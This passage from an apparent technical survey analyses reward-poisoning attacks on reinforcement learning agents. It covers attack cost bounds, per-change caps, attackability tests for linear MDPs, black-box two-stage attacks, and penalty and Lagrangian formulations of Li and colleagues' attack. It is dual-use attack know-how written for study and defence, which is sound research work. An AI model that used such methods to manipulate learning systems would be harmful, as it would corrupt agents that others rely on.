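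Rakhsha and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for learners with low regret. Regret is the reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. Many algorithms keep it sublinear, meaning the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. If the target policy is the best in the poisoned environment by a clear margin, every deviation from it adds to the regret, so a learner with sublinear regret can deviate only on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero. The attacker's changes add up to at most the largest single change multiplied by the number of deviations, so their total is sublinear too.

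This was tested in the four-state chain and in a nine-state navigation task, with a margin of 0.1. Against UCRL, an algorithm with sublinear regret, the average attack cost per step kept falling. Against Q-learning with a fixed exploration rate of 0.001, it fell and then levelled off. Because this learner never stops exploring, it keeps deviating from the target policy, and the total cost grows slowly but in proportion to time. The attack that also altered feedback for target actions had a total cost proportional to time against both learners.

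The margin now has two opposing effects. A larger ε makes each intervention more expensive, but the bound on the number of deviations is proportional to 1/ε. Suppose that the bound for some learner comes to 50/ε deviations, and take the two-state example's price of 1 + ε for each:

| Margin ε | Change per deviation | Bound on deviations | Bound on total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 500 | 550 |
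| 1 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 25 | 75 |

These figures favor a large margin for an online attacker and a small one for an offline attacker, but they assume a value of 50 for the learner's regret, which is measured on the poisoned rewards and may depend on ε. Moving left earns 0 and the attack lowers the reward for staying to −ε, so each stay forgoes an immediate reward of ε, and the same number of deviations produces more regret at a larger margin. A larger margin therefore helps the attacker only if it leads the learner to give up staying sooner, as it might where rewards are noisy. For learners with discounted rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues bound the deviations by the number of suboptimal steps the algorithm takes, with no explicit factor of 1/ε.

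### A cap on each change

So far the attacker has been free to make each change as large as it needs. Zhang and colleagues impose a cap, Δ, on every single change to the reward, and ask whether the attacker can still hold a Q-learner to the target policy in all but a finite number of rounds. They show that the answer is no below one threshold and yes above another. Both depend on how far, in the worst state, the target action's true Q-value falls below that of the best alternative. For a gap of g and a target policy that names one action per state, the thresholds are

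- ½(1 − γ) · g, below which the attacker must eventually fail, and
- ½(1 + γ) · g, above which some attack succeeds.

These are the same expressions as in the maximum-norm bounds for batch attacks, with the margin set to zero. Here they apply to a learner that updates step by step, and the lower one holds even if the attacker reacts to everything the learner does. The proof compares the attacked learner with two imaginary learners that see the same states and actions, one with Δ added to every reward and one with Δ subtracted. The attacked learner's Q-values stay between those of the other two, which converge to the true values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ).

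A third threshold gives the defender a stronger guarantee. It replaces the target's gap with the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. If the attacker's changes stay below this threshold, the attacker fails to enforce its target and the learner ends up with the truly optimal policy.

In the two-state example, where the target is to move in both states, the gap is 1 and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. The attacker needs only a cap just above 0.5, which lets it raise the reward for moving to above 0.5 and lower the reward for staying to below 0.5. With a cap below 0.5, moving appears to earn at most Δ per step and staying at least 1 − Δ, which is more, so no attack can keep the learner moving. Caps between 0.5 and 0.95 are therefore sufficient in this example, although the theorem does not cover them.

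Huang and Zhu had earlier described a "robust region" for Q-learning, a range of falsified signals that can never produce the target policy. Its size is the distance from the learner's true Q-table to the nearest table that would produce the target policy, multiplied by 1 − γ. In the two-state example, the nearest such table is 0.5 away, since the attacker can raise one Q-value and lower the other by that much, so the region extends to changes of 0.05. This agrees with the lower threshold above. Zhang and colleagues point out that Huang and Zhu's attacker is more restricted, because its change to the signal may depend only on the current state and action. This restriction guarantees that Q-learning converges, but it makes the attack slow.

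### How fast an adaptive attacker succeeds

Non-adaptive attacks are slow because the attacker must wait for the learner to discover the poisoned rewards. A learner that explores by occasionally acting at random may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to try every action in every state. Zhang and colleagues show that this happens in their main example, a chain of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the right-hand end gives 1. Part of the attacker's goal is to make the learner keep walking into the wall at the left-hand end.

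In the attack that Zhang and colleagues construct, an adaptive attacker can put the desired action ahead of the other actions in one update, using a single change calculated from the learner's current Q-table. The attacker also uses temporary targets to steer the learner to each target state. It starts with the state that is hardest to reach, installs the target action there, and moves on to the next without undoing the actions already installed. The polynomial guarantee holds only if the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states.

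For the five-state chain with γ = 0.9, the calculated lower threshold is 0.0069 and the upper one is 0.132. In simulation, the adaptive attack needed a cap of 1 to work at full strength. Under the constructed non-adaptive attack, with a cap of 0.2, the learner's Q-table did not yield the target policy in an average of 9,430 rounds out of 100,000. The adaptive attack, with a cap of 1, averaged 30.4 such rounds, and a version refined by a deep reinforcement learning algorithm needed 13.

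The difference in caps probably explains only a little of that contrast. When Zhang and colleagues searched for the best non-adaptive attack at each cap, a higher cap improved it only slightly. In another experiment they gave every attack a cap of 2 and lengthened the chain from 3 to 12 states. The number of rounds the non-adaptive attack took grew roughly exponentially with the chain's length, while the number the adaptive attacks took grew roughly linearly. However, adaptive attacks need a large enough cap to have an advantage. At a cap of 0.1 they did no better than the non-adaptive ones. All the attacks still succeeded at that cap, even though it is below the upper threshold, which confirms that the threshold is not tight.

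### Environments in which rewards are linked

When a learner keeps its Q-values in a table, an attacker can change the reward for one action without affecting the learner's estimates for any other. In large environments, learners instead describe each pair of state and action by d numbers, called features, and estimate a weight for each feature, so a reward recorded for one action changes the estimates for others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features, with episodes of fixed length. They call such an environment attackable for a target policy if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of T episodes, with a total change to the rewards that grows more slowly than T.

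The test for attackability is a convex program that maximises ε while leaving the target actions' rewards unchanged. The Euclidean norm of the reward weights may not exceed √d at any step of the episode. The environment is attackable exactly when the largest ε is positive.

A one-step problem with a single feature shows how an environment can resist an attack. The target action has a feature value of 0.5, its rival has 1, and the true weight is 1, so the rewards are 0.5 and 1. If the target's reward stays at 0.5, the weight must be 1 and the rival's reward must also be 1, so the target's reward can exceed the rival's by at most −0.5. An attacker could report a reward of 0 whenever the learner tries the rival, but each unaltered reward from the target action would again suggest a weight of 1, and the learner would infer that the rival's reward is 1. The attacker would therefore have to keep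 falsifying rewards. If the two actions instead depend on separate features, with values 0.5 and 1 and true weights of 1, the attacker can change the rival's weight to −1 within the norm limit and obtain a gap of 1.5.

When the largest ε is positive, the attack works like the target-sparing ones above. The number of times the learner deviates is at most its regret divided by ε, and each intervention has a bounded size. To prove the converse, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that no sublinear attack can control, and they use LSVI-UCB. If LSVI-UCB followed the target policy in nearly every episode, a sublinear amount of tampering would be spread over so many visits that its estimates for the target actions would be almost correct. Those estimates would then yield a solution to the program with a gap of at least zero, which is impossible when the largest ε is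 negative.

"Robust" therefore means that at least one ordinary learner resists attacks that change little, though other learners may not. The proof also uses a version of LSVI-UCB that, unlike the usual one, pulls its estimates towards zero more strongly as training goes on. When the maximum is exactly zero, the argument covers only attacks of the form the program describes.

Whether an environment counts as robust also depends on the limit placed on the rewards. In an episodic version of the two-state example, with a separate feature for each of the four state-action pairs, the norm limit is 2. The attacker can lower both rewards for staying to −√2, and the largest gap is about 1.41. If the learner only accepts rewards between 0 and 1, the largest gap is 0, so the same environment counts as robust.

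Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that their result recovers earlier ones. It matches known conditions for linear bandits when episodes last one step, and an unreachable target constructed by Rangi and colleagues gives a gap of −0.1. They also claim that if a cap of Δ on each change replaces the norm limit, the largest gap is

2/(1 + γ) · (Δ − Δ₃),

where Δ₃ is the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues.

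This equation fails on the two-state example, where Δ₃ is 0.95. With the cap Δ set to 0.97, it gives a gap of about 0.02. The best gap is actually 2Δ − 1, or 0.94, if the attacker may change every reward by up to Δ. Under the program's constraints, the attacker cannot change the reward for moving, so the best gap is Δ − 1, or −0.03, and the environment is not attackable. The proof in the appendix derives an upper limit on ε and then replaces it with a smaller number as though the two were equal. The expression describes the margin guaranteed by the attack that Zhang and colleagues construct, which also changes the target actions' rewards. It is therefore a valid lower bound on what an attacker with that freedom can achieve, but not the value of the program.

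### Without knowledge of the environment

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also give a two-stage black-box attack. In the first stage, the attacker feeds the learner artificial rewards that favour the target policy, and estimates from the observed transitions whether that policy now looks best. Once it does, the learner produces many episodes under the target policy, and the attacker records their true rewards. In the second stage, it uses these records to estimate how much worse each rival action must look. From then on, it lowers only the rewards for rival actions, apart from a limited correction for the first stage's artificial rewards.

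If the first stage lasts about √T episodes, the total cost grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of episodes then raises the bound by about 68 per cent. The result requires a learner that builds an optimistic model of the environment. The attacker also needs a set of states that the learner never leaves, and enough varied data from it. The theorem assumes, without proof, a limit on how much the first stage disturbs the learner's later performance. If either stage fails, a different attack might still work.

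### How well the test predicts attacks

Few practical tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find features in which a task is approximately linear, for three control tasks and for FrozenLake, a small grid world. Because the training is random, different runs on the same task gave features that the program classified differently. For each task they collected 100 versions classified as vulnerable and 100 as robust, then attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes with full knowledge of the environment to test two predictions. The attacker's cumulative cost should flatten out only in vulnerable versions, and the learner should show the target behaviour only in those versions. The table gives the share of versions that behaved as predicted.

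| Task | Vulnerable: cost | Vulnerable: behaviour | Robust: cost | Robust: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The predictions are good, though the criteria are fairly loose. To judge how much an attack must change, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the early part of each run and checked whether the later totals fell below it, which is weak evidence about growth beyond 20,000 episodes. For Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that the attacker wants to run backwards, a negative average speed counted as success. For FrozenLake, an attack succeeded if the agent did not reach its original goal. The same task can receive either label, so the test classifies a learned set of features and does not establish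 that Half-Cheetah itself is safe or unsafe. The researchers say that their guarantee may not carry over to the underlying task.

They also tested how input errors affect the classification on randomly generated linear MDPs with 20 states and five actions. When the largest gap was above 0.1 or below −0.1, the classification was right in at least 98 per cent of cases, even with the strongest noise in the reward weights. For gaps between those values, accuracy fell from 98 per cent without noise to 60 per cent with the strongest noise. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the classification, but noise in the features often did, even at low levels. In the control tasks, the features are themselves estimates.

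## How does the gap constraint become a penalty, and why must its coefficient grow?

If the attacker knows the environment and leaves its transitions alone, standard convex software finds the smallest attack that satisfies every margin condition. An attacker that learns about the environment as it goes instead improves its plan in many small steps, and a step that makes the attack smaller may also violate a margin condition. Li and colleagues therefore move the margin conditions into the objective. The attacker may leave a gap below ε, but doing so adds a penalty to the quantity it is minimising, and the weight on that penalty rises as the attack proceeds.

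### The squared hinge

For every state s and every action a other than the target action, Li and colleagues add the penalty term

(ρ/2) · [Q(s, a) + ε − Q(s, π†(s))]₊²,

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The bracket contains the shortfall, the amount by which the gap is smaller than ε. With ε = 1 and ρ = 5, a gap of 0.8 adds 0.1 to the objective and a gap of 0 adds 2.5. A gap of 1 or more adds nothing, because the expression in the bracket is then zero or negative. The graph is flat wherever the margin holds and curves upwards where it fails, hence the name "squared hinge".

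The rest of the objective is half the sum of the squared reward changes, plus a similar term for any changes to the transitions. When the margin is a hard constraint, the same attack minimises both the Euclidean norm of the changes and half its square. With a penalty, the choice between them matters, because the attacker trades the size of the changes against the shortfall, and ρ sets their relative weight.

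This penalty is cut off at zero, so it stops rewarding the attacker for a wider gap once the margin is met. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise the habit in deep learning of adding the constraint function itself to the objective with a fixed coefficient c. In the two-state example, such a term would keep rewarding a wider gap even after the margin was met. The gap would be 2c − 1, so c = 1 would give the desired gap of 1, but c = 5 would give a gap of 9. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations, such as the squared hinge, from their criticism.

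### The two-state example with a penalty

As before, the cheapest way to make the learner move in both states is to raise each reward for moving from 0 to x and lower each reward for staying from 1 to 1 − x. The gap is then 2x − 1, and with ε = 1 the shortfall is 2 − 2x. Half the sum of the four squared changes is 2x², and the two penalty terms add up to ρ(2 − 2x)². The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives

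x = 2ρ/(2ρ + 1) and a gap of (2ρ − 1)/(2ρ + 1).

| Coefficient ρ | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Gap | Euclidean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

The learner prefers to move as soon as ρ exceeds 0.5, but no finite ρ produces the full gap of 1. *The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) explains that this is because a squared penalty has zero slope at the boundary. Suppose the attacker has exactly the gap it wants and moves the rewards back towards their true values by a tiny amount t. Its cost falls in proportion to t, while the penalty rises only in proportion to t², which is much smaller. The attacker therefore always does better by giving up a little of the margin, unless the true rewards already satisfied it.

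The size of the shortfall depends on the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the smallest possible objective rises as the required margin increases. In the example, the multiplier is 1 for each state and the shortfall is 2/(2ρ + 1), or roughly 1/ρ, which is the multiplier divided by the coefficient. This relation holds generally for squared penalties, so the attacker can use it to estimate an unknown multiplier. *Complexity of quadratic penalty methods with adaptive accuracy under a PL condition* (Goyens and Grapiglia, 2026) uses the coefficient times the remaining violation as the estimate. At ρ = 5 in the example, this is 5 × 0.18, or about 0.91.

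A smaller margin ε needs a larger coefficient ρ, because the target action overtakes the competing action only when ρ exceeds 1/(2ε). With ε = 0.1 the threshold is 5, so an attacker using ρ = 1 would change the rewards, but the learner would still stay where it is.

An upper gap G would add a second hinge for each rival action:

(ρ/2) · [Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a) − G]₊².

The cap hinge is zero until the gap exceeds G, so neither hinge is active between ε and G. In the earlier variant with a third action, "wait", a margin of 1 and a cap of 3, the margin hinge raises the reward for moving and the cap hinge lowers it. The two cancel exactly, so the reward stays at 0. With ρ = 5 for both hinges, the gap to staying is 0.67 and the gap to waiting is 3.33. Each condition therefore fails by 0.33, compared with a shortfall of 0.18 without the cap. The cap doubles the multiplier on the margin, and the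 learner now prefers moving only once ρ exceeds 1.

### The price of a large coefficient

Choosing an enormous ρ at the outset would remedy this, but the resulting objective is hard to minimize by small steps. Gradient descent, the simplest such method, repeatedly changes each reward by a step size times the slope of the objective. The largest safe step size depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes.

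In the two-state example, the curvature is 1 + 2ρ in the direction that widens both gaps, because both the cost and the penalty contribute to it. In directions that don't change the gaps, such as raising all four rewards together, only the cost contributes and the curvature is 1. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is therefore 1 + 2ρ, or 11 at ρ = 5 and 101 at ρ = 50. Gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2/(1 + 2ρ), which is about 0.18 at ρ = 5 and 0.02 at ρ = 50.

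Steps small enough for the steep direction make very slow progress in the flat one. Suppose the attacker starts from the earlier plan, which lowers only the reward for staying, to −1. The gap is already right, but the attacker can reduce the cost only by raising all four rewards. With a step size of 1/(1 + 2ρ), the remaining distance halves about every 7 steps at ρ = 5 and every 70 steps at ρ = 50.

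Larger steps do not help. If the attacker starts from the true rewards with ρ = 50 and a step size of 0.1, the first step takes the reward for moving to 10 and the reward for staying to −9, a gap of 19. The penalty is then zero, and the attacker needs 22 more steps to bring the gap back below 1. After that, the gap keeps oscillating between about 0.8 and 2.6. The learner would still move, but the attacker would be changing the rewards more than it needed to.

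The choice of variables also affects the conditioning. Li and colleagues take gradient steps on the Q-values the attacker wants to induce. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the condition number in these variables is about 840 even with no penalty. Raising all four Q-values by 1 changes each reward by only 0.1, so the objective is very flat in that direction. A penalty with ρ = 50 raises the condition number to about 10,000.

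Methods that also use curvature are affected much less. Goyens and Grapiglia minimised a standard test function with 1,000 variables, restricted to the surface of a sphere. Gradient descent needed 4,316 iterations in total, while a second-order method needed 146 and took much less time. An attacker that works from samples would also have to estimate the curvature.

### Raising the coefficient step by step

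The classical compromise is to start with a small ρ, find the approximate minimum, then raise ρ and minimize again from that point. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) multiplies the coefficient by a constant factor each time, and warns that the subproblems become hard to solve if it grows too rapidly. Goyens and Grapiglia raise it by 20 per cent each time in their experiments. At that rate, it takes 26 increases to get from ρ = 1 to ρ = 100, which brings the gap in the two-state example to within 0.01 of the margin.

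For equality constraints, Goyens and Grapiglia show that a final coefficient proportional to 1/τ is enough to bring the violation below a tolerance τ, if the constraints are sufficiently regular near the points that satisfy them. Linear constraints that do not duplicate one another meet this requirement. Without this regularity, the best bound they give is proportional to 1/τ². The two-state example behaves like the regular case, since a shortfall of τ requires ρ = 1/τ − 1/2.

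Solving the early problems precisely has little benefit, because their solutions are only starting points. Goyens and Grapiglia therefore accept a larger error while the constraints are still far from satisfied. On their test problem, this cut gradient steps from 3,259 to 1,570 for the same required final accuracy. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) also allows approximate solutions, computed with randomly sampled gradients.

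Li and colleagues don't use separate rounds. Their attacker raises ρ after each step, while the learner is training. The growth of ρ, the step size and the noise in the data then have to be compatible, and theory is most useful for working out when they are.

### What the theory guarantees

Li and colleagues cite *Convergence Rate of a Penalty Method for Strongly Convex Problems* (Nedić and Tatarenko, 2020) for the rising coefficient. That paper covers problems with linear inequality constraints and a strongly convex objective, which is one that curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. An attack on rewards alone, in a known environment, fits this description because half the squared cost is strongly convex and, once the target policy is fixed, the gaps are linear in the rewards.

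Nedić and Tatarenko, however, use a different penalty, a one-sided Huber function. It starts to rise when the gap falls to a small width δ above the margin, curves upward until the gap is δ below the margin, and then rises in a straight line. At the margin, its slope is half its maximum, whereas the squared hinge's slope is zero. Each step of their method uses the gradients of the objective and of the penalty for one randomly chosen constraint. They recommend a coefficient that grows as k^(1/4), where k is the number of steps so far, a width that shrinks at least as fast as k^(−3/4), and a step size of 1/k. They state that the expected squared distance to the solution then falls as 1/√k.

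The proof of that rate contains an error. One term measures how far the minimum moves each time the penalty changes, and an exponent in it has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, the argument no longer shows that the method converges under the recommended schedule. A different proof does cover the schedule when the width shrinks as k^(−3/4). Nedić and Tatarenko (2023), in *Huber Loss-Based Penalty Approach to Problems with Linear Constraints*, show that the method converges to an optimal solution with probability one under four conditions:

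- the coefficient grows without limit;
- the step sizes add up to infinity, so that the method can travel as far as it needs to;
- the products of step size, coefficient and width have a finite sum;
- the squares of step size times coefficient have a finite sum.

The last condition limits how fast the coefficient may grow, because each step multiplies the randomness of the chosen constraint by the coefficient. With a step size of 1/k, the coefficient may grow as k^(0.49) but not as k^(0.5). The later paper also proves convergence rates for the expected error in the objective at a weighted average of the iterates. For suitable schedules, this error falls almost as fast as 1/k for strongly convex objectives and 1/√k for other convex ones.

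These schedules increase ρ too slowly for the squared hinge. If ρ grows as k^(1/4), it reaches only 10 after 10,000 steps. Even at the exact minimum of the squared-hinge objective, the gap in the two-state example would then be 0.90, and it could not come within 0.01 of the margin until about 100 million steps. With the Huber function, leaving out the paper's scaling factors, the same coefficient and a width of 0.001 give a gap of 1.0008. The coefficient can grow slowly in this case because the shrinking width brings the gap to the margin.

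Lu and Xiao (2025), in *First-order methods for stochastic and finite-sum convex optimization with deterministic constraints*, analyse the squared hinge itself. Their coefficient grows much faster, as (k + 4)^1.5, and passes 100 at the 18th step. They shrink the step size as the coefficient grows, and use accelerated gradient descent to recover some of the lost speed. After k steps, the violation is at most a constant times k^(−3/4) in every run, not only on average. The expected objective is within a constant times (log k)/√k of the optimum.

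A constant coefficient of K^1.5, where K is the total number of steps, gives nearly the same guarantee and avoids the logarithm, but the user must know K in advance. The coefficient therefore doesn't have to grow during a run of known length, though it must be larger for longer runs and tighter tolerances. Lu and Xiao found that the growing coefficient generally did better in practice.

Their result requires convex constraints that the optimiser knows exactly, a bounded set of candidate solutions, and gradient estimates that are correct on average. The attack by Li and colleagues also alters transition probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex, and it replaces some exact quantities with running estimates. Neither theory covers this attack, and Li and colleagues leave the proof of convergence to future work. In their maze experiment, the learner's gap settled at the required 1.0, which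 is encouraging, but the experiment covers only one small environment.

The coefficient can still grow too fast even when the step size is divided by it. Suppose the attacker starts again from the plan that lowers only the reward for staying, uses a step size of 1/(1 + 2ρ), and doubles ρ after each step, starting from 1. The total length of its steps is then finite. The gap approaches 1, but the rewards settle at about 0.58 for moving and −0.42 for staying. The attack works, but its attack cost is 2.17 instead of 2, and further steps will not lower it.

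### A penalty with a kink

Without the square, the penalty is ρ · [shortfall]₊, which rises linearly once the margin is violated. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) derives the slopes of both versions. The slope of the squared hinge is proportional to the violation, so it fades as the violation shrinks, while the slope of the plain hinge is the same for any violation.

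In the two-state example, this penalty gives a gap of 2ρ − 1 for ρ up to 1, and exactly 1 for any larger ρ. At ρ = 1, widening the gap slightly reduces the penalty by as much as it raises the cost. Optimisers call such a penalty exact. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) gives the general rule that the coefficient can be set to the largest absolute value among the multipliers. With the third action and the cap, both multipliers are 2, so the penalty is exact from ρ = 2.

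The attacker does not know the multipliers in advance, but guessing too high still works. The drawback is the kink at the margin, where the slope changes abruptly. With ρ = 2 and a fixed step size of 0.1, the slope near the solution is about 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so each reward keeps jumping by about 0.1 and the gap by about 0.2. The steps have to shrink for the attack to converge.

Rounding off the kink makes the objective smooth again but introduces a small error. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty that is quadratic for violations up to a chosen width and linear beyond it. At a finite coefficient, this brings the violation below the width but not to zero. With ρ = 2 and a width of 0.1, the gap in the two-state example is 0.95. The curvature near the solution is 41, the same as for a squared hinge with ρ = 20, so a narrow width again requires small steps.

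The Huber function of Nedić and Tatarenko errs in the opposite direction, because it starts penalizing before the margin is violated. With ρ = 5 and δ = 0.1, the gap is 1.06. Nedić and Tatarenko note that for convex problems the coefficient can stay fixed if it is large enough, and only the width has to shrink, but how large the coefficient must be depends on constants that are hard to compute.

### Multipliers and a shifted margin

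The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed coefficient c of the crude penalty with an adjustable multiplier λ for each constraint. The multiplier rises when the gap is too small and falls when the gap is larger than necessary, though never below zero. In the two-state example, minimising the objective for a given λ produces a gap of 2λ − 1. Suppose λ starts at 0 and each update adds a quarter of the shortfall. The successive gaps are then −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and they approach the required gap of 1 without any large coefficient. If each update adds the whole shortfall instead, λ alternates forever between 0 and 2, and the gap alternates between −1 and 3.

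Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed coefficients on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried the same 20 values as fixed coefficients and as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the fixed coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. The comparison favours multipliers over the crude linear penalty, but it does not show how a squared hinge with a rising coefficient would have done.

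The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work by Hestenes and Powell in the 1960s, which Rockafellar extended to inequalities. Each round minimises the objective with both terms, then adds ρ times the shortfall to the multiplier λ. In the two-state example, each round divides the error in λ by 1 + 2ρ. With ρ = 5, the gap is 0.82, 0.983 and 0.9985 after the first three rounds. The squared hinge alone would need ρ = 665 for the same accuracy, with a condition number of 1,331 instead of 11. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, the coefficient no longer has to grow so fast as the multiplier approaches its correct value.

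The squared term also damps the oscillations of the plain Lagrangian method. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that dual optimistic ascent, a popular way of damping the multiplier updates, is equivalent to adding the squared term when the optimiser takes a single gradient step between updates.

A simpler correction is to set the margin larger than the gap the attacker wants. In the two-state example with coefficient ρ, a margin of 1 + 1/ρ produces a gap of exactly 1. At ρ = 5, the margin is 1.2. The extra 0.2 is the multiplier λ divided by ρ. The augmented Lagrangian method makes the same adjustment automatically, because adding a multiplier to a squared hinge is equivalent to shifting its margin by λ/ρ.

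| Method | Gap in the two-state example | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Squared hinge, ρ = 5 | 0.82 | 11 |
| Squared hinge, ρ = 50 | 0.98 | 101 |
| Squared hinge, ρ = 5, margin 1.2 | 1 | 11 |
| Absolute-value penalty, ρ ≥ 1 | 1 | kink at the margin |
| Lagrangian, third round | 0.5 | 1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, ρ = 5, third round | 0.9985 | 11 |

The shifted margin works well here because both states have the same, known multiplier. In a larger environment, the multipliers differ across states and actions, and many are zero because the rival action was already poor. Raising every margin by enough to satisfy the hardest constraint would widen other gaps beyond ε and increase the cost of the attack. An attacker who only wants the learner to adopt the target policy may not need the correction, since a gap of 0.82 is enough.

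Li and colleagues chose the penalty over a Lagrangian because a Lagrangian needs a multiplier for every constraint, which can complicate problems with many states and actions. This burden looks modest for the margin conditions. The earlier example with 100 states and five actions would need fewer multipliers than the 500 Q-values the attacker already stores. Ramirez and colleagues measured an increase in training time of about 5 per cent in one experiment and under 2 per cent in another, though with far fewer constraints. The penalty is easier to set up because it has only one coefficient to schedule. But the augmented Lagrangian reaches the required margin with much better conditioning, at least on the two-state example.

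## Can the attack be computed when the environment is unknown?

The penalty method uses the Bellman equation, which requires the transition probabilities. A black-box attacker does not know these probabilities and sees only a stream of records, each with a single next state. It can study the environment first and attack later, or attack from the start and correct its plan as more records arrive.

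*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* describes U2, which attacks a series of learners in turn. It uses false rewards to make the early learners collect data about the environment, then uses that data to poison the later ones. With well-chosen settings, its attack cost is not much higher than that of the best white-box attack. Li and colleagues object that it is hard to decide when to switch from exploring to attacking. The two-stage attack of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues begins its second stage after a set number of episodes. In *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) also try to infer what is happening inside an unknown learner and adapt the attack to it.

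Li and colleagues attack from the start. They combine the squared hinge and its growing coefficient with gradients estimated from the learner's own records.

### Swapping next states

Their attacker sits between the environment and the learner. It receives each record first and may replace the reward and the next state. To replace a next state, it draws a substitute at random from the states that the action can lead to, giving each the same chance, and swaps it in with probability δ(s, a). If n states are reachable, the learner experiences the transition probabilities

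P̄(s′ | s, a) = (1 − δ(s, a)) · P(s′ | s, a) + δ(s, a) / n

for each reachable s′. The attacker can do this without knowing P, but it must know which states are reachable. Li and colleagues assume that it does, and call the assumption mild because the attacker could learn the list by watching.

This gives the attacker much less control than in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues, where it could move probability from the best next state to the worst. Here the attacker sets a single number per action, which moves all the probabilities closer to equal. In the two-state example, each action has only one possible next state, so swapping has no effect.

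### The objective

The attacker keeps three tables: the poisoned rewards r̄, the swapping probabilities δ, and the Q-values Q̄ that it wants the learner to end up with. It chooses them to minimise

½ Σ (r̄(s, a) − r(s, a))² + (w/2) Σ δ(s, a)² + (ρ/2) Σ [Q̄(s, a) + ε − Q̄(s, π†(s))]₊²,

subject to the Bellman equation

Q̄(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ · Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) · Q̄(s′, π†(s′)).

The first sum measures the change to the rewards and the second the change to the transitions, and w sets their relative weight. The third sum is the squared hinge on the margin, taken over all actions other than the target action. The Bellman equation stays a hard constraint because adding its squared error to the objective as a penalty does not work correctly with sampled data.

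### Why one sample is not enough

Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the target action's value under Q̄ is 10 in one state and 0 in the other. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted future value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the poisoned reward is 1 and the action's value under Q̄ is 5.5, the Bellman equation holds exactly, so its squared error is 0.

The attacker cannot see this from one record. If the learner lands in the better state, the right-hand side is 1 + 9 = 10 and the error is −4.5. If it lands in the worse state, the right-hand side is 1 and the error is 4.5. The squared error is 20.25 in both cases. Averaging over more records does not help, because the average squared error always includes the variance of the discounted next-state value, which is 20.25.

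Gradient descent on these squares would reduce the variance by pulling the values of the two states together, even though they were already correct. The derivative of a squared error is twice the error times the derivative of the error, and both factors depend on the next state. In the example, using the same next state for both factors gives an average derivative of 4.05 with respect to the better state's value, so the attacker would lower that value. The correct derivative is 0, which the attacker would get on average if it computed the error from one next state and the error's derivative from a second, independent one.

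Researchers call this the double-sampling problem. Getting a second sample requires returning to the same state and taking the same action again, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible for someone intercepting a learner's experience. Solving the Bellman equation for r̄ and substituting the result into the first sum doesn't avoid the problem, because that sum then contains the square of an expected value over next states.

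### The reward as a lower-level variable

Li and colleagues split the problem into two levels. The attacker chooses Q̄ and δ at the upper level to minimise the objective, and r̄ at the lower level to minimise the squared Bellman error with Q̄ and δ held fixed. Since r̄ may take any value, the minimum error is always zero. The lower-level solution therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, so the two-level problem is equivalent to the original.

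This helps because the derivative of the Bellman error with respect to r̄ is 1. The next state therefore enters the gradient only once, through the error, and one sample gives a correct gradient on average. In the example, a record that ends in the better state gives a reward of 5.5 − 9 = −3.5, and one that ends in the worse state gives 5.5. If the attacker moves r̄ a little towards each value, r̄ settles around the average, 1.

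The upper level can then use the stored r̄ instead of a second sample. It multiplies r̄ − r, which summarises many earlier records, by a quantity that depends on the latest next state. The published algorithm updates r̄ with the latest record just before using it, so the two factors are not quite independent. In the example, with a step size of 0.1 for r̄, a tenth of the original bias remains. This remaining bias disappears as the step size shrinks.

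Neither Q̄ nor δ could replace r̄ at the lower level. With Q̄ there, the derivative of the error would again involve the next state. With δ there, the attacker might be unable to satisfy the Bellman equation, since δ must lie between 0 and 1. For the same reason, the method depends on unlimited rewards. If the learner accepted only rewards between 0 and 1, r̄ could get stuck at the edge of that range with the Bellman equation still violated.

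A Lagrangian method could also get around double sampling, but it would need the many multipliers that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their own method also stores a number for every state-action pair, but the attacker needs that number anyway because it is the reward to be reported.

### Three updates

For each record, the attacker makes three adjustments.

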